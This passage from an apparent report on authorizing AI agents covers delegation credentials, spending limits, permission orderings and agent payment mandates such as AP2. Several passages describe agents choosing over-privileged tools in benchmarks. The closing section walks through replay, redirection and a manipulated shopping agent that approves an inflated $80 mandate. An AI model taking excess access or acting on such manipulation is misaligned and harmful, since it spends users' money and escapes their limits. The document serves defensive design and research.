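*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the same approach to an agent's purpose. An agent allowed to summarize contracts may create a helper whose purpose is only to format the summaries. If the agent tries to give the helper a new place to send data, the system blocks the delegation before the helper does anything. The number of further delegations allowed must also fall at each step, so every chain ends.

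Madhira nevertheless advises against delegating authority from one organization's agent to another's. A chain of signatures shows where the authority came from, but not who controlled the software that used it. A break-in at one company could also expose authority that another company had granted. If a separate business runs the label agent, the bakery's agent should hire it as a service, and the label agent should order under its own company's credentials. Suppliers would see fewer long chains, but the label company would owe them payment and would need its own way to collect from the bakery.

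### The weekly limit

The credential omits the owner's $5,000 weekly limit because none of the four types can express it. A numeric limit compares one number in the order with one number in the credential, and the order doesn't show what the bakery has spent elsewhere.

More careful checking by each supplier wouldn't help, because separate checks can't protect a shared budget, as *Global Coherence* (2026) proves. The paper offers two main remedies: one shared record of the total, or a separate budget for each agent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, names limits on totals as one of the two main unsolved problems. *AIP* treats the budget in each token as a ceiling for that token alone and leaves the total to the system that runs the agents.

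Madhira describes three optional ways to enforce a running total. In the simplest, the credential contains the signed address of a record of the bakery's spending. The supplier looks up the total before accepting an order and must refuse the order if it can't reach the record.

In the second, the agent carries a signed voucher showing how much it has left. Each supplier checks the voucher, subtracts the new order and signs an updated one. This avoids a central record, but a supplier dealing with a stranger can't tell whether the voucher is the latest one. For example, if voucher 7 shows $3,000 remaining and the agent spends $2,000 at one supplier, it receives voucher 8, which shows $1,000. The agent can then present voucher 7 to a second supplier, which hasn't seen voucher 8 and so accepts another $2,000 order. The bakery is now $1,000 over its limit. Madhira requires vouchers to carry a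 sequence number and to be recent, which shortens the time in which an old voucher can be reused but doesn't prevent it.

The third method sets aside part of the budget before each order. The bakery doesn't know at the start of the week which suppliers it will use, so its server could wait until the agent finds the box supplier, then reserve $1,400 and issue a credential valid for one order, at that supplier, on that day. The supplier can check its own records to see whether the agent has already used the credential, and doesn't need to know about the weekly limit. This seems the best fit for strangers, although the server has to be online when the agent needs the credential, and money reserved for an abandoned order stays unavailable until the credential expires.

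Someone also has to decide which spending counts toward the same limit. Wei and Xiong point out that an agent can split one job into several tasks, each with its own budget. If the owner approves four $5,000 tasks in a week, the agent can spend $20,000 without exceeding any task's limit. They would therefore set a limit for the principal as well as for each task.

### Kinds of delegation

The ways of giving authority to an agent could also come from a fixed list. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) defines six types, shown here with examples from the bakery.

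| Type | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Full | The agent may do anything the owner may do, including buying an oven |
| Scoped | The agent may only order packaging |
| Conditional | The agent may order only while it runs on the bakery's own network |
| Depth-bounded | The agent may pass its authority on once, or not at all |
| Temporal | The agent's authority ends on 31 March |
| Group | The authority counts only if two of the bakery's three owners approve it |

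Most of these permissions can be combined, like the building blocks of property law. They also overlap. Ibrahim and Li describe a time limit as a special case of a condition, and a full delegation with a condition attached is a conditional delegation.

Ibrahim and Li designed the types for use within one organization. Their system keeps a live map of who has delegated what to whom, and an agent may open a document only if the map connects the agent to a person who may open that document. They proved that adding these rules leaves people's existing access unchanged, and they measured the system's speed on artificial data. The design assumes a central authority that all the agents can reach, which a supplier and an unknown bakery don't share. It also leaves each field to decide when one scope is narrower than another.

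Fewer than six types are probably enough for dealing with strangers. Madhira's constraints already express most limits on scope and time, and a full delegation is too dangerous to show to a shop that only needs to know about packaging. The form would also need blanks for how many times the agent may pass on its authority and how many people had to approve it.

Current standards supply parts of this but don't combine them. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) found no standard profile that issues a short-lived token with narrower authority at each step of a delegation, ties the token to the receiving agent's identity, and has something other than the language model enforce it.

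### Combining two sets of limits

An agent may be subject to limits from two places at once, such as the authority it received and the restrictions of its job. Muruaga gives an exact rule for combining them. A scope *S* has four parts: the resources an agent may use (*R*), the actions it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*), and the pairs of actions it may not take in the same session (*X*). The combination, called the meet, is

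*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

The symbol ∩ means the items that appear in both lists, and ∪ means the items that appear in either. A permission therefore applies only if both sides grant it, while a prohibition applies if either side sets it. The table combines the purchasing agent's scope with the scope the bakery has set for any agent that buys labels.

| Part | Purchasing agent | Role of label buyer | Result |
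| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Resources | Box shop, label shop, design folder | Label shop, design folder, print archive | Label shop, design folder |
| Actions | Order, change address, read designs, send email | Order, change address, read designs | Order, change address, read designs |
| Data | Public, internal | Public, internal, confidential | Public, internal |
| Forbidden pairs | Read designs and send email | Change address and order | Both pairs |

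The first forbidden pair stops an agent from emailing the bakery's designs to an outsider, and the second stops it from sending goods to a new address. The label agent can't send email, so the first pair no longer has any effect, but it stays on the list. The result is the same whichever scope comes first, and applying the same limits twice changes nothing. Several people can therefore restrict an agent without coordinating the order.

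The supplier can apply the same principle to a credential and its own rules, but it can't block the forbidden pairs of actions. The label shop sees the order, but it may not know that the agent changed the delivery address in the bakery's system a minute earlier. Muruaga's design sends every action through a single checkpoint under the principal's control, but its record covers only one session, so an attacker who spreads the two actions over two sessions gets through.

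### When the website sets the limits

A shop may also want to say what agents can do on its site, whatever their principals allow. In *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose that each website publish its rules in a file called `agent-permissions.json`. They modelled it on robots.txt, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

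Each rule has a verb, such as `click_element` or `submit_form`, and a selector, which picks out a part of the page. It then says whether the action is allowed, and may add modifiers such as a maximum rate or a requirement for human approval. The box supplier could write:

```
{ "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#place-order",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }
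```

A site can let an agent press the order button only after a person has confirmed the order. The browser software that controls the agent can check such a rule before each click. Other rules are in plain English, with a standard opening such as MUST or MUST NOT. A site might say that agents must not send users direct messages, and the language model has to work out what counts as one. Marro and colleagues warn that a hostile site could use this text to manipulate agents, so agents should treat it as untrusted. A site can also list interfaces it would prefer agents to use instead of its pages.

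The file doesn't cover what the bakery allows. The agent needs permission from both the bakery and the supplier, and the supplier still has to check the bakery's credential, if there is one.

The proposal handles unfamiliar terms in the opposite way to Madhira's. New versions may add optional fields, and an older agent may ignore the ones it doesn't know. If the supplier added a modifier capping agents' orders at $500, an older agent could ignore it and try to order $1,400 worth of boxes. Refusing every unknown field would prevent this, but each addition to the standard would then lock out agents that hadn't been updated. Ignoring unknown fields is tolerable here because the file only states the site's wishes, and the supplier's own system can still reject the order. By contrast, a supplier that ignores an unknown term in the bakery's credential may remove the only limit on the purchase.

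Nothing forces an agent to obey the file. Marro and colleagues expect reputable companies to comply so that websites won't block their agents, but acknowledge that many data scrapers ignore robots.txt. They have built a software library for agents and a tool that generates the file for websites. They write that the standard's effect will depend on adoption.

### Who decides what counts as packaging?

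Anyone may add a type of constraint to Madhira's list if they define how to test it, how to narrow it and what happens when it fails. Suppliers must refuse types they don't recognize, so each in effect has its own closed list, which may be longer than another's.

The bigger gap is in the words that go into the constraints. The shared vocabulary has 27 field names. Every supplier's software must recognize eight, covering who issued and who holds the credential, where it is valid, what it permits and when. It needs to recognize the names for amounts, currencies and recipients only when a credential uses them. The vocabulary has a field for the permitted action but no list of actions to put in it, and no word for packaging. Madhira leaves the missing terms to industry vocabularies that trade groups or regulators would maintain, and suggests starting with insurance and supply-chain records.

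Suppliers could keep their own field names and map them to the shared vocabulary, for example by matching `invoice_total` to `core.amount`. If the mapping is missing, out of date or contradictory, or connects a number to a text field, the supplier must refuse the order. But those checks can't catch every mistake. Madhira defines `core.amount` as the value of the current action but doesn't specify whether it includes tax or delivery. One supplier might map it to the price before tax and another to the final total. Both fields are numbers, so both mappings pass, and the limit is as ambiguous as `order_total` was in the Biscuit token.

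Madhira accepts that a bad mapping can make software apply the right rule to the wrong field, and calls this the central tradeoff of the design. The alternative is to make every company use the same internal field names, which would limit the system to firms that had already agreed on them.

Fixed types of constraint move some of the difficulty into each trade's definitions, but they also reduce it. Nobody has to work out again how to compare amounts, whether a delegate's authority is narrower than the delegator's, or what to do with an unknown condition. A supplier also has to connect its catalogue to an industry vocabulary only once, instead of interpreting the wording of every bakery and florist. Each trade still needs a list of actions and categories, defined precisely enough to settle whether a label printer counts as packaging. Writing these lists is slow, and several industries may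 produce incompatible ones.

The proposal helps agents find out in advance where their credentials will work. Each supplier would publish a signed list of the vocabularies and versions it accepts. The bakery's agent could read this list before showing its credential, and so waste less time on suppliers that would refuse it.

Madhira had not built a working version of this design by May 2026, and lists a reference program, speed measurements and a shared set of test cases as work to be done before standardization. The test cases matter most because the design's main promise is that two suppliers with separately written software will make the same decision about the same order, and nobody has yet tested this.

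## Can real permissions be sorted into a few levels?

The simplest closed vocabulary is a ladder, such as read, write and administer, where each level includes everything below it. Any supplier could learn one quickly, and delegation would be easy to check, since an agent with "write" could pass on "write" or "read" but not "administer". A ladder can't replace the bakery's limits, because a $40 order and a $40,000 order are on the same level. It might be a useful first filter, though, if every permission had a clear place on it.

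Researchers already use permission levels to test whether agents take more power than they need. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark with five levels: looking at summary information, reading content, making reversible changes, taking a single irreversible action, and acting in bulk or as an administrator. Each model is given a request and 20 "skills" (written instructions for kinds of task) and should choose the lowest-level skill that can do the job. The ten models tested failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, nearly always by choosing a skill that was too powerful. However, the prompt didn't show them the levels or ask them to prefer lower ones.

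*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that gives an agent six tools that can all complete the task, three of them more powerful than necessary. The ordinary tools fail temporarily when the agent first tries them. Three of the eleven models used a powerful tool too early in under 10% of the 544 scenarios, but Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%.

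These benchmarks can't show whether real permissions fit into ordered levels, because their designers made sure the test cases did. Li and colleagues built their skills so that each request has exactly one correct minimum, and Yang and colleagues had reviewers discard any case where the difference in privilege was unclear. Both choices make sense for grading models. Even so, the two people who checked 200 of the FORTIS answers disagreed on seven, mostly over whether one broad tool or several narrow ones gave the agent less power.

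Rough levels can still help by warning the agent. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) labels every tool in ToolPrivBench as read, write or administer and gives it a penalty from 1 to 10. Showing these labels to one large model, Qwen3.5-397B, cut the share of scenarios in which it chose a powerful tool too early from 38.4% to 19.1%. Most of that gain was only delay, because the model tried each ordinary tool once and then used the powerful one anyway. When the prompt also included an instruction to use the least privilege possible, the share of tasks it finished without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

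Parkinson and colleagues replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers, and the labels kept most of their benefit on both models they tested. A supplier deciding whether to ship goods needs more precision, but people don't fully agree on where the levels begin. An independent rater chose the same level for 82% of 150 sampled tools, and 20 of the 27 disagreements were between "write" and "administer".

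### Permissions that have no order

Suppose the box supplier offers three permissions:

- A: order packaging
- B: order packaging and read old invoices
- C: order packaging and change the delivery address

A is smaller than both B and C, because each allows everything A does and more. But B and C each allow something the other doesn't, so neither is smaller. Mathematicians call an ordering that may leave some pairs unranked a partial order. B and C form an antichain, a set in which no item ranks above or below any other.

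If the supplier offers all three, an agent that only needs to order boxes should get A. If the supplier offers only B and C, either is enough and neither is smaller than the other, so the choice depends on whether the owner worries more about someone reading her invoices or about her boxes going to the wrong address. On a ladder of read, write and administer, both would probably count as "write", so she wouldn't see that she had a choice.

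Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often this happens in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish to tell developers which permissions unlock which operations. If *M(s)* is the set of operations that permission *s* unlocks, then

*s ≤ t* exactly when *M(s) ⊆ M(t)*

A permission *s* is no larger than a permission *t* if *t* unlocks every operation that *s* unlocks. A grant is a set of one or more permissions, and it unlocks every operation that any of them unlocks. A grant is sufficient for a task if it unlocks every operation the task needs. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant unlocks a strict subset of the same operations.

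The Microsoft table covers Graph, the interface other software uses to reach a company's Microsoft email, files and calendars. It contains 22,305 bindings between operations and the permissions that allow them. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations, and nearly half of those that need a permission accept any one of several, up to 73 for a single operation.

Xu grouped related operations from the tables into tasks, such as everything a program can do with one kind of record, then computed every minimal grant for each task.

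| Source | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, software acting for a user with a work account | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, software acting on its own | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, software acting for a user with a personal account | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all operations on one kind of resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random sets of two, three or five operations | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

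These results are exact for the tables, but they don't show how often a working agent has to make such a choice. Nobody has published records of the tasks that agents carry out with these permissions. If most agents only read calendars and send email, the relevant figure could be much higher or lower than 30%. The tasks also overlap a good deal, and the 147 unresolved tasks in the first row come from only 51 different antichains.

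### What happens when a ladder ranks them anyway

Microsoft gives almost every Graph permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. In the two main types of access, 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs of permissions had the same level. For example, a program that has to list and create access grants can use either of two level 4 permissions, one that unlocks 355 operations and another that unlocks 11.

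A tie isn't exactly a mistake when neither permission contains the other. But Microsoft's levels also tied about 61% of the pairs that do have a correct order, and when Xu counted each distinct pair only once, the levels tied pairs with and without a correct order at almost the same rate. So the ties mainly show that four levels are too few to separate permissions of very different sizes.

Google publishes no levels, so Xu approximated the FORTIS ladder using the names and types of Google's operations. Depending on the version, this approximation tied 90.7% to 98.7% of the incomparable pairs, meaning it put both permissions on the same level. A version that used only the type of web request tied about nine in ten pairs at both companies, so most of the extra ties come from the ladder rather than Google's permissions.

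A ladder with more levels would produce fewer ties, but its designer would have to decide what makes one permission larger than another. In Xu's main example, a program that only needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, has two minimal choices.

| | `bigquery` | `cloud-platform.read-only` |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operations unlocked | 286 | 565 |
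| Services reached | 10 | 27 |
| Operations that change something | 144 | 61 |

A company that fears leaks would prefer the first, which reaches fewer services, while one that fears damage to its data would prefer the second. Xu used the type of request and the name of the operation to infer that a read-only permission can make changes, so some of the 61 may be harmless.

Xu compared grants by these three measures and by whether they give access to any administrative functions. For 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, at least two measures ranked the grants in opposite orders. The figure was 23.4% for Microsoft software acting for a user with a work account and 15.7% for software acting on its own. Any single ranking of these grants depends on an opinion about which risk matters more, and a hospital could reasonably rank them differently from a bakery.

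The choice of minimal grant can also greatly change how many operations are unlocked. One minimal grant for editing a message in Microsoft Teams unlocks 6 operations, and another unlocks 265. More typically, the largest minimal grant unlocks two to four times as many operations as the smallest.

### How models choose between grants

Agents increasingly decide which permission to request. Xu gave six frontier models a series of tasks, each with a list of permission grants that would work.

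In the first test, every option was minimal. When the models saw only the permissions' names, as a working agent normally would, they chose the grant that unlocked the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one that unlocked the most 20.6% of the time. When Xu also told them how many operations each grant unlocked, they chose the smallest grant 79.9% of the time.

The second test mixed minimal grants with unnecessarily large ones and asked the models to choose the one that gave the least additional authority. Over 1,708 decisions, they chose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time, but the grant with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as safe as the chosen grant on all four of Xu's measures and safer on at least one, so those choices are hard to justify as a matter of preference.

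A model can choose from a list more easily than it can write a request from scratch. When it writes its own request, it can also ask for too little or invent a permission that doesn't exist. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. MiniScope, a system that computes a small set of permissions for an agent's plan and asks the user to approve it, could do this on its approval screen. The bakery's owner would need the alternatives described in plain words, such as "read your invoices" or "change your delivery address", because she couldn't easily choose between 286 operations and 565.

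### How many actions are there to sort?

Microsoft and Google each control their own list of operations, but nobody controls the list of everything agents can do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counted 177,436 public tools released between November 2024 and February 2026. They all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for software to offer tools to agents. Tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of downloads in that time. A download doesn't prove that an agent used the tool, and download figures were available for only about a fifth of the software packages, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares.

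A later and much larger count, by Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026) in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, found 1,328,233 tools. They searched 17 marketplaces and read the tools' source code, whereas Stein relied on written descriptions and left out projects that nobody had marked as a favourite, so the difference isn't all growth. The fastest growth may be over, since Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol*, found that it peaked on the code-sharing site GitHub in March 2026. Even so, a committee that approved every action individually would never catch up, because there are already so many tools and new ones have become easier to make. By Stein's count, the share of new tool packages written with AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026.

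Many of these tools do the same thing under different names. Tang and colleagues found 18 that send an email through Gmail, including `gmail_send` and `send_via_gmail`. They sorted the whole collection into 58,915 capabilities, nearly a quarter of which had only one tool. That is still too many for a general list, but a box supplier would need only the few for orders, deliveries and invoices.

Automatic sorting also isn't accurate enough to decide permissions. Tang and colleagues checked pairs of tools from the same category and found that 85% did comparable jobs. That is good enough for finding a replacement tool, but if permission for one tool automatically covered the rest of its category, agents would often get powers that nobody meant to give them. In Stein's study, software sorted tools more reliably into three broad groups, based on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts, than into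 the narrowest job categories. Human experts agreed with its choice of broad group 81% of the time. These groups are fairly easy to apply but too coarse for permissions.

### What applications ask for

Developers of Microsoft 365 applications have a long list of permissions to choose from. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) looked at more than 8,000 of these applications and could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Those 1,069 applications requested more than 300 different permissions, with each requesting between 1 and 32.

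A few permissions were very common and most of the others were rare, which is much the same pattern Merrill and Smith assumed for property rights. Almost half the applications asked to read the user's basic profile, and more than a third asked for each of two standard sign-in permissions. But these common permissions only establish who the user is, so a short list based on popularity would leave out most of what the applications are for.

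Some applications asked for much more than they seemed to need. Mindomo, which draws mind maps, needs to save its diagrams, but it requested `Files.ReadWrite.All`, which lets it read and change every file in the organization. A holiday-booking application asked to edit every employee's calendar. These requests are signs of excessive access, but Longo and colleagues didn't examine how applications used their permissions, so the study can't show whether any abused them.

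Microsoft offers narrower permissions that cover a single team or chat, but few applications use them. They are so rare that the software Longo and colleagues used to detect unusual requests flagged two applications largely because they requested these permissions. Adding a narrow form to a list achieves little if developers can still request the broad one.

### Why a list of constraints is different

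These findings are a strong argument against expressing agents' permissions as levels on a single scale, but a much weaker one against using a short list of constraint types, such as limits on amounts and dates.

Permissions with constraints can still be incomparable. For example, neither "up to $2,000 until 31 March" nor "up to $500 until 30 June" is broader, because each allows orders that the other forbids. Xu's tables leave out such limits, and Xu expects that finer detail would only increase the number of incomparable pairs.

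But a supplier only has to decide whether a particular order falls within the permission it has received. It can check a $1,400 order on 16 February against either of those two without ranking them. When the purchasing agent delegates to the label agent, the supplier checks that the label agent's permission fits inside the purchasing agent's and refuses it if it doesn't. Both checks need only a partial ordering of permissions.

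The person who grants the permission does have to compare the options, and constraints help her by letting her narrow one. Xu points out that a company could remove any antichain by adding a permission that unlocks only what the competing grants have in common, which for B and C would be A. With named permissions, somebody has to create and publish A, and combining B and C only gives the agent more power. Adding a constraint can only narrow a permission, so the owner could add one to B that allows only orders, provided that the supplier's software recognizes it.

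The difference between the two companies suggests that the design of the permission list also matters. Google's tasks were about a tenth as likely as Microsoft's to lack a single smallest grant, which Xu attributes to Google's narrower permissions for each service. Part of the gap may come from the tasks, because Xu had to group the two companies' operations differently. Between 41% and 67% of the incomparable pairs arose because a company offered no permission of intermediate size within an existing area, and it could add one fairly easily. Many of the rest would need a permission that covers separate products.

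Longer lists aren't always better, though. Within Google's services, in about two-thirds of the pairs of permissions, both permissions unlocked exactly the same operations. Some of these pairs may differ in which files or records they reach, which the tables don't show, but any that don't differ only give developers extra names to learn. Xu's method needs only a table of permissions and operations, so the designers of a new list could use it to find missing and redundant forms before suppliers have to support the list.

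## How have payment systems standardized what an agent may do?

Payment companies have gone further than anyone else in reducing an agent's authority to a few standard forms. The most detailed forms are in the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in September 2025. In April 2026, Google released version 0.2 and donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's agent payments group. The FIDO Alliance's *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions* describes AP2 as a foundation for the group to evaluate and develop, so version 0.2 is not yet a FIDO standard.

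### Two mandates

A credential in AP2 is a mandate, and there are two types. The Checkout Mandate shows a shop that the agent may buy certain goods. The Payment Mandate shows the companies that handle the money that the agent may pay for them. Either one can be closed, meaning that it covers one finished order, or open, meaning that it sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists these contents:

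| | Checkout Mandate | Payment Mandate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Required in the closed form | Type and version, the cart as signed by the shop, a hash of that cart | Type and version, a hash of the same cart, payee, amount and currency, means of payment |
| Optional in the closed form | Creation and expiry times | Creation and expiry times, payment date, risk data, the company that starts a bank transfer |
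| Limits available in the open form | Allowed shops, acceptable products and quantities | Amount range, total budget, how often the agent may reuse the mandate, allowed payees, allowed means of payment, allowed transfer companies, payment dates, a link to one open Checkout Mandate |

The hash is a short string computed from the signed cart. If anyone changes the cart, the hash no longer matches. Because both mandates contain the same hash, nobody can use the payment for a different order.

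That makes ten kinds of limit. Anyone may define another by publishing its unique name, its fields and a rule for testing it, but a shop or payment company must treat any limit it doesn't recognize as failed. Each recipient therefore has, in effect, its own closed list of limits it recognizes, as with Madhira's typed constraints.

### An order with the owner present

Suppose the bakery's owner is at her desk when the agent finds $1,400 worth of cake boxes.

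1. The agent and the supplier put together a cart, and the supplier signs it.
2. The agent asks the bakery's credential provider, such as a digital wallet, which cards it can use, and picks one.
3. The agent drafts a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate.
4. A "trusted surface", which is a screen that no language model controls, shows the owner both mandates. She approves with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
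5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet. The wallet verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent sends the Checkout Mandate and the token to the supplier, which confirms that the cart is the one it signed and requests payment.
7. The supplier's payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this cart. The supplier and the processor then each sign a receipt.

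The supplier has to trust whoever controls the signing key. In one arrangement, the trusted surface signs with a digital credential that an outside issuer has already given the owner, and the same credential can serve many agents. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs on the owner's behalf, so suppliers have to decide whether to trust each agent company separately.

Neither arrangement proves that the owner has authority to commit the bakery's money. Blackburn and colleagues point out that a finance director can hold a delegation that the company has since amended. Likewise, an employee whose authority has been amended could still hold a valid card credential and sign a valid mandate.

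AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* assigns the mandate checks to the wallet and to the card network if it takes part, not to the bank that issued the card. The bank may receive the Payment Mandate, but it approves, declines or challenges the charge as it does now. If the bank also runs the wallet, it has to do the wallet's checks.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that shops, issuers and networks don't yet routinely exchange information about what a consumer has authorized an agent to do. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments. The framework is meant to give everyone involved in a card payment access to that information.

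### An order while the owner is away

Suppose the boxes cost $1,600 on Monday, but the owner wants to pay no more than $1,500. She can let the agent wait for a lower price.

1. The agent drafts an open Checkout Mandate for 500 of product CB-10 from this supplier, and an open Payment Mandate for up to $1,500 to the same supplier. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday.
2. The owner approves them on the trusted surface and leaves.
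3. On Wednesday the price drops to $1,400. The agent fills a cart, and the supplier signs it.
4. The agent writes the two closed mandates and signs them with its own key.
5. The wallet receives the open and closed Payment Mandates. It checks the signature on the open one, confirms that the agent's key is the one named there, and compares the amount and payee with the limits. Then it issues a token.
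6. The supplier receives the open and closed Checkout Mandates and checks that the cart contains exactly 500 of CB-10.
7. Payment and receipts follow as before.

With two mandates, the supplier checks the goods, because it knows its own products, and the wallet checks the money. The supplier doesn't need to see the Payment Mandate, so the owner can hide from the supplier that she would have paid $1,500.

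If the supplier can't evaluate one of the limits, it can return an error called `unresolved_constraint`, and the agent can ask the owner to approve the order herself. This takes her some time, but it saves a sale that would have been lost if the supplier had simply refused.

### How well do the forms fit the bakery?

The Wednesday order suits AP2 because the owner knew the product and the shop in advance. Her original, broader permission doesn't fit as well.

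| The owner's term | Closest AP2 form | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $2,000 an order | `payment.amount_range` | Good |
| $5,000 a week | `payment.budget` | Partial, because the total never resets, so she must sign a new mandate every week |
| Until 31 March | Expiry time on each mandate | Good, although the specification recommends the shortest workable period |
| Packaging only | `checkout.line_items` | Poor, because it takes product identifiers and exact quantities, not categories |
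| The agent may hire a label agent | None | Version 0.2 leaves delegation between agents out of its scope |

The wallet approves every payment under the mandate, so it can track total spending against the budget, which suppliers checking separately could not do. If the mandate allowed cards from two wallets, though, each wallet would have records of only its own payments unless the two exchanged them.

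AP2 avoids the argument over "packaging" because its short list of standard limits has no "packaging" limit. But the short list also keeps the owner from giving the permission she wants. She can list particular boxes, or name a few shops that sell only packaging, but neither helps with a supplier that the agent discovers next week. She could invent a "packaging" limit, but suppliers would have to refuse it until they had adopted it.

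Even the forms for money have gaps. The specification defines the maximum in `payment.amount_range` as a whole number of cents, but its example gives 100.50. It defines `payment.budget` as a number without specifying dollars or cents. If the owner enters 500000 to mean $5,000 in cents, a wallet that reads the number as dollars would allow $500,000. The specification also forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the recipient rejected the previous one, which is hard to reconcile with a limit designed for repeated use. These are ordinary drafting errors, and FIDO can fix them for everyone by correcting the specification.

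### Where free text survives

Each product in a Checkout Mandate has an identifier and a title. The owner reads the title, but the supplier's software compares only the identifiers. A mandate that paired the title "Cake boxes" with a label printer's identifier would pass the supplier's check.

AP2 also leaves the cart's contents largely open. In one of the documentation's examples, the cart includes the shop's return policy as a phrase. The field for risk data has no fixed contents, though payment companies may use it when deciding whether to approve a charge.

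The largest piece of free text is the owner's initial request to the agent. AP2 lets the agent's developer decide how the agent turns that request into limits. The standard defines what the signed limits mean, and the trusted surface gives the owner a chance to notice if they are wrong.

### What the other schemes fix

OpenAI and Stripe publish the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce* (2026) describes its core as five checkout operations: create, retrieve, update, complete and cancel. These define how the bakery's agent places an order, but not what the owner allowed. The original 2025 release did restrict the payment token to one shop and set a maximum amount and an expiry time. These limits cover a single purchase but not a standing permission.

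Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly about identity. An agent signs its web requests so that a shop can tell it from an unknown bot, and indicates whether it is browsing or ready to pay. Visa also offers a wallet for agents, Visa CLI. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) covers a new version from November. A payment credential, like a company card, shows that an agent has access to money but doesn't show that it has permission to buy.

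Mastercard has two schemes. Agent Pay gives registered agents their own payment tokens. Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, is closer to AP2 and lets users authorize agents and control what they do. Mastercard contributed it to FIDO alongside Google's AP2. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) describes it as a way to keep agents accountable for purchases they make in the user's absence.

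| Scheme | Agent's identity | Checkout steps | Content of authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 | Mostly left to other systems | Left to other systems | Two mandates and ten kinds of limit |
| ACP | Not its main purpose | Five operations | A few limits on the payment token |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Signed requests | Not covered | None beyond the agent's stated purpose |
| Mastercard's schemes | Registered agents with tokens | Not covered | Signed user authorization that works with AP2 |

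A shop may use several of these schemes at once because they do different jobs. For instance, Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handles the checkout steps and can include AP2 mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that the mandates take effect only if both the business and the agent's platform support them.

### What attackers can still do

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay found that version 0.1 of the AP2 specification didn't require anyone to check whether a mandate had already been used, or whether it had reached the shop it was meant for. An agent that got no reply to a $1,400 order might send the same mandate again and pay twice. Someone who copied a mandate from a log could also redirect it to another shop that used the same payment processor.

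In simulations of attacks that repeated or redirected a mandate, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of them. A second verifier accepted each mandate only once, which stopped repeats at the same shop but not redirection. A third compared the mandate with the task, agent, shop and permitted action, which stopped redirection but not repeats. A verifier with both checks stopped every attack and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request, even at 10,000 requests a second.

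The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the test included only attacks that the two checks rule out. A real payment processor might also catch duplicates in other ways. But the result shows that safe reuse rules add little overhead, so people writing a standard have little reason to leave them out.

Version 0.2 ties each payment more firmly to its cart and tells agents not to sign overlapping orders. It allows wallets, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but does not require them to. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) still lists replay as a threat to this version and rates its severity at up to 6.7 out of 10, just below the paper's 7.0 threshold for a high threat.

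Their list has 48 threats, eight of which reach the high band in at least one way of setting up the system. One of the eight is tampering with the risk data. They built a test system and carried out attacks that covered all eight. In the most instructive one, a user wants one camera for at most $50:

1. The shopping agent relies on a second agent to flag any mandate that exceeds the user's request. A change to the second agent's instructions has made it accept deviations that seem justified.
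2. The merchant's catalogue claims that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom". Its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and names no payee.
3. The shopping agent copies the range into the mandate. It has no payee to copy, so it leaves that limit out.
4. The trusted surface shows the user an $80 ceiling and no restriction on the payee, both explained as headroom. She gets no warning and approves.
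5. The merchant charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

AP2 is built on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent attackers from manipulating an agent with hidden instructions, so it relies on the signed limits to cap the damage. Here the limit stopped the merchant from taking $81, but the attacker had helped to set that limit.

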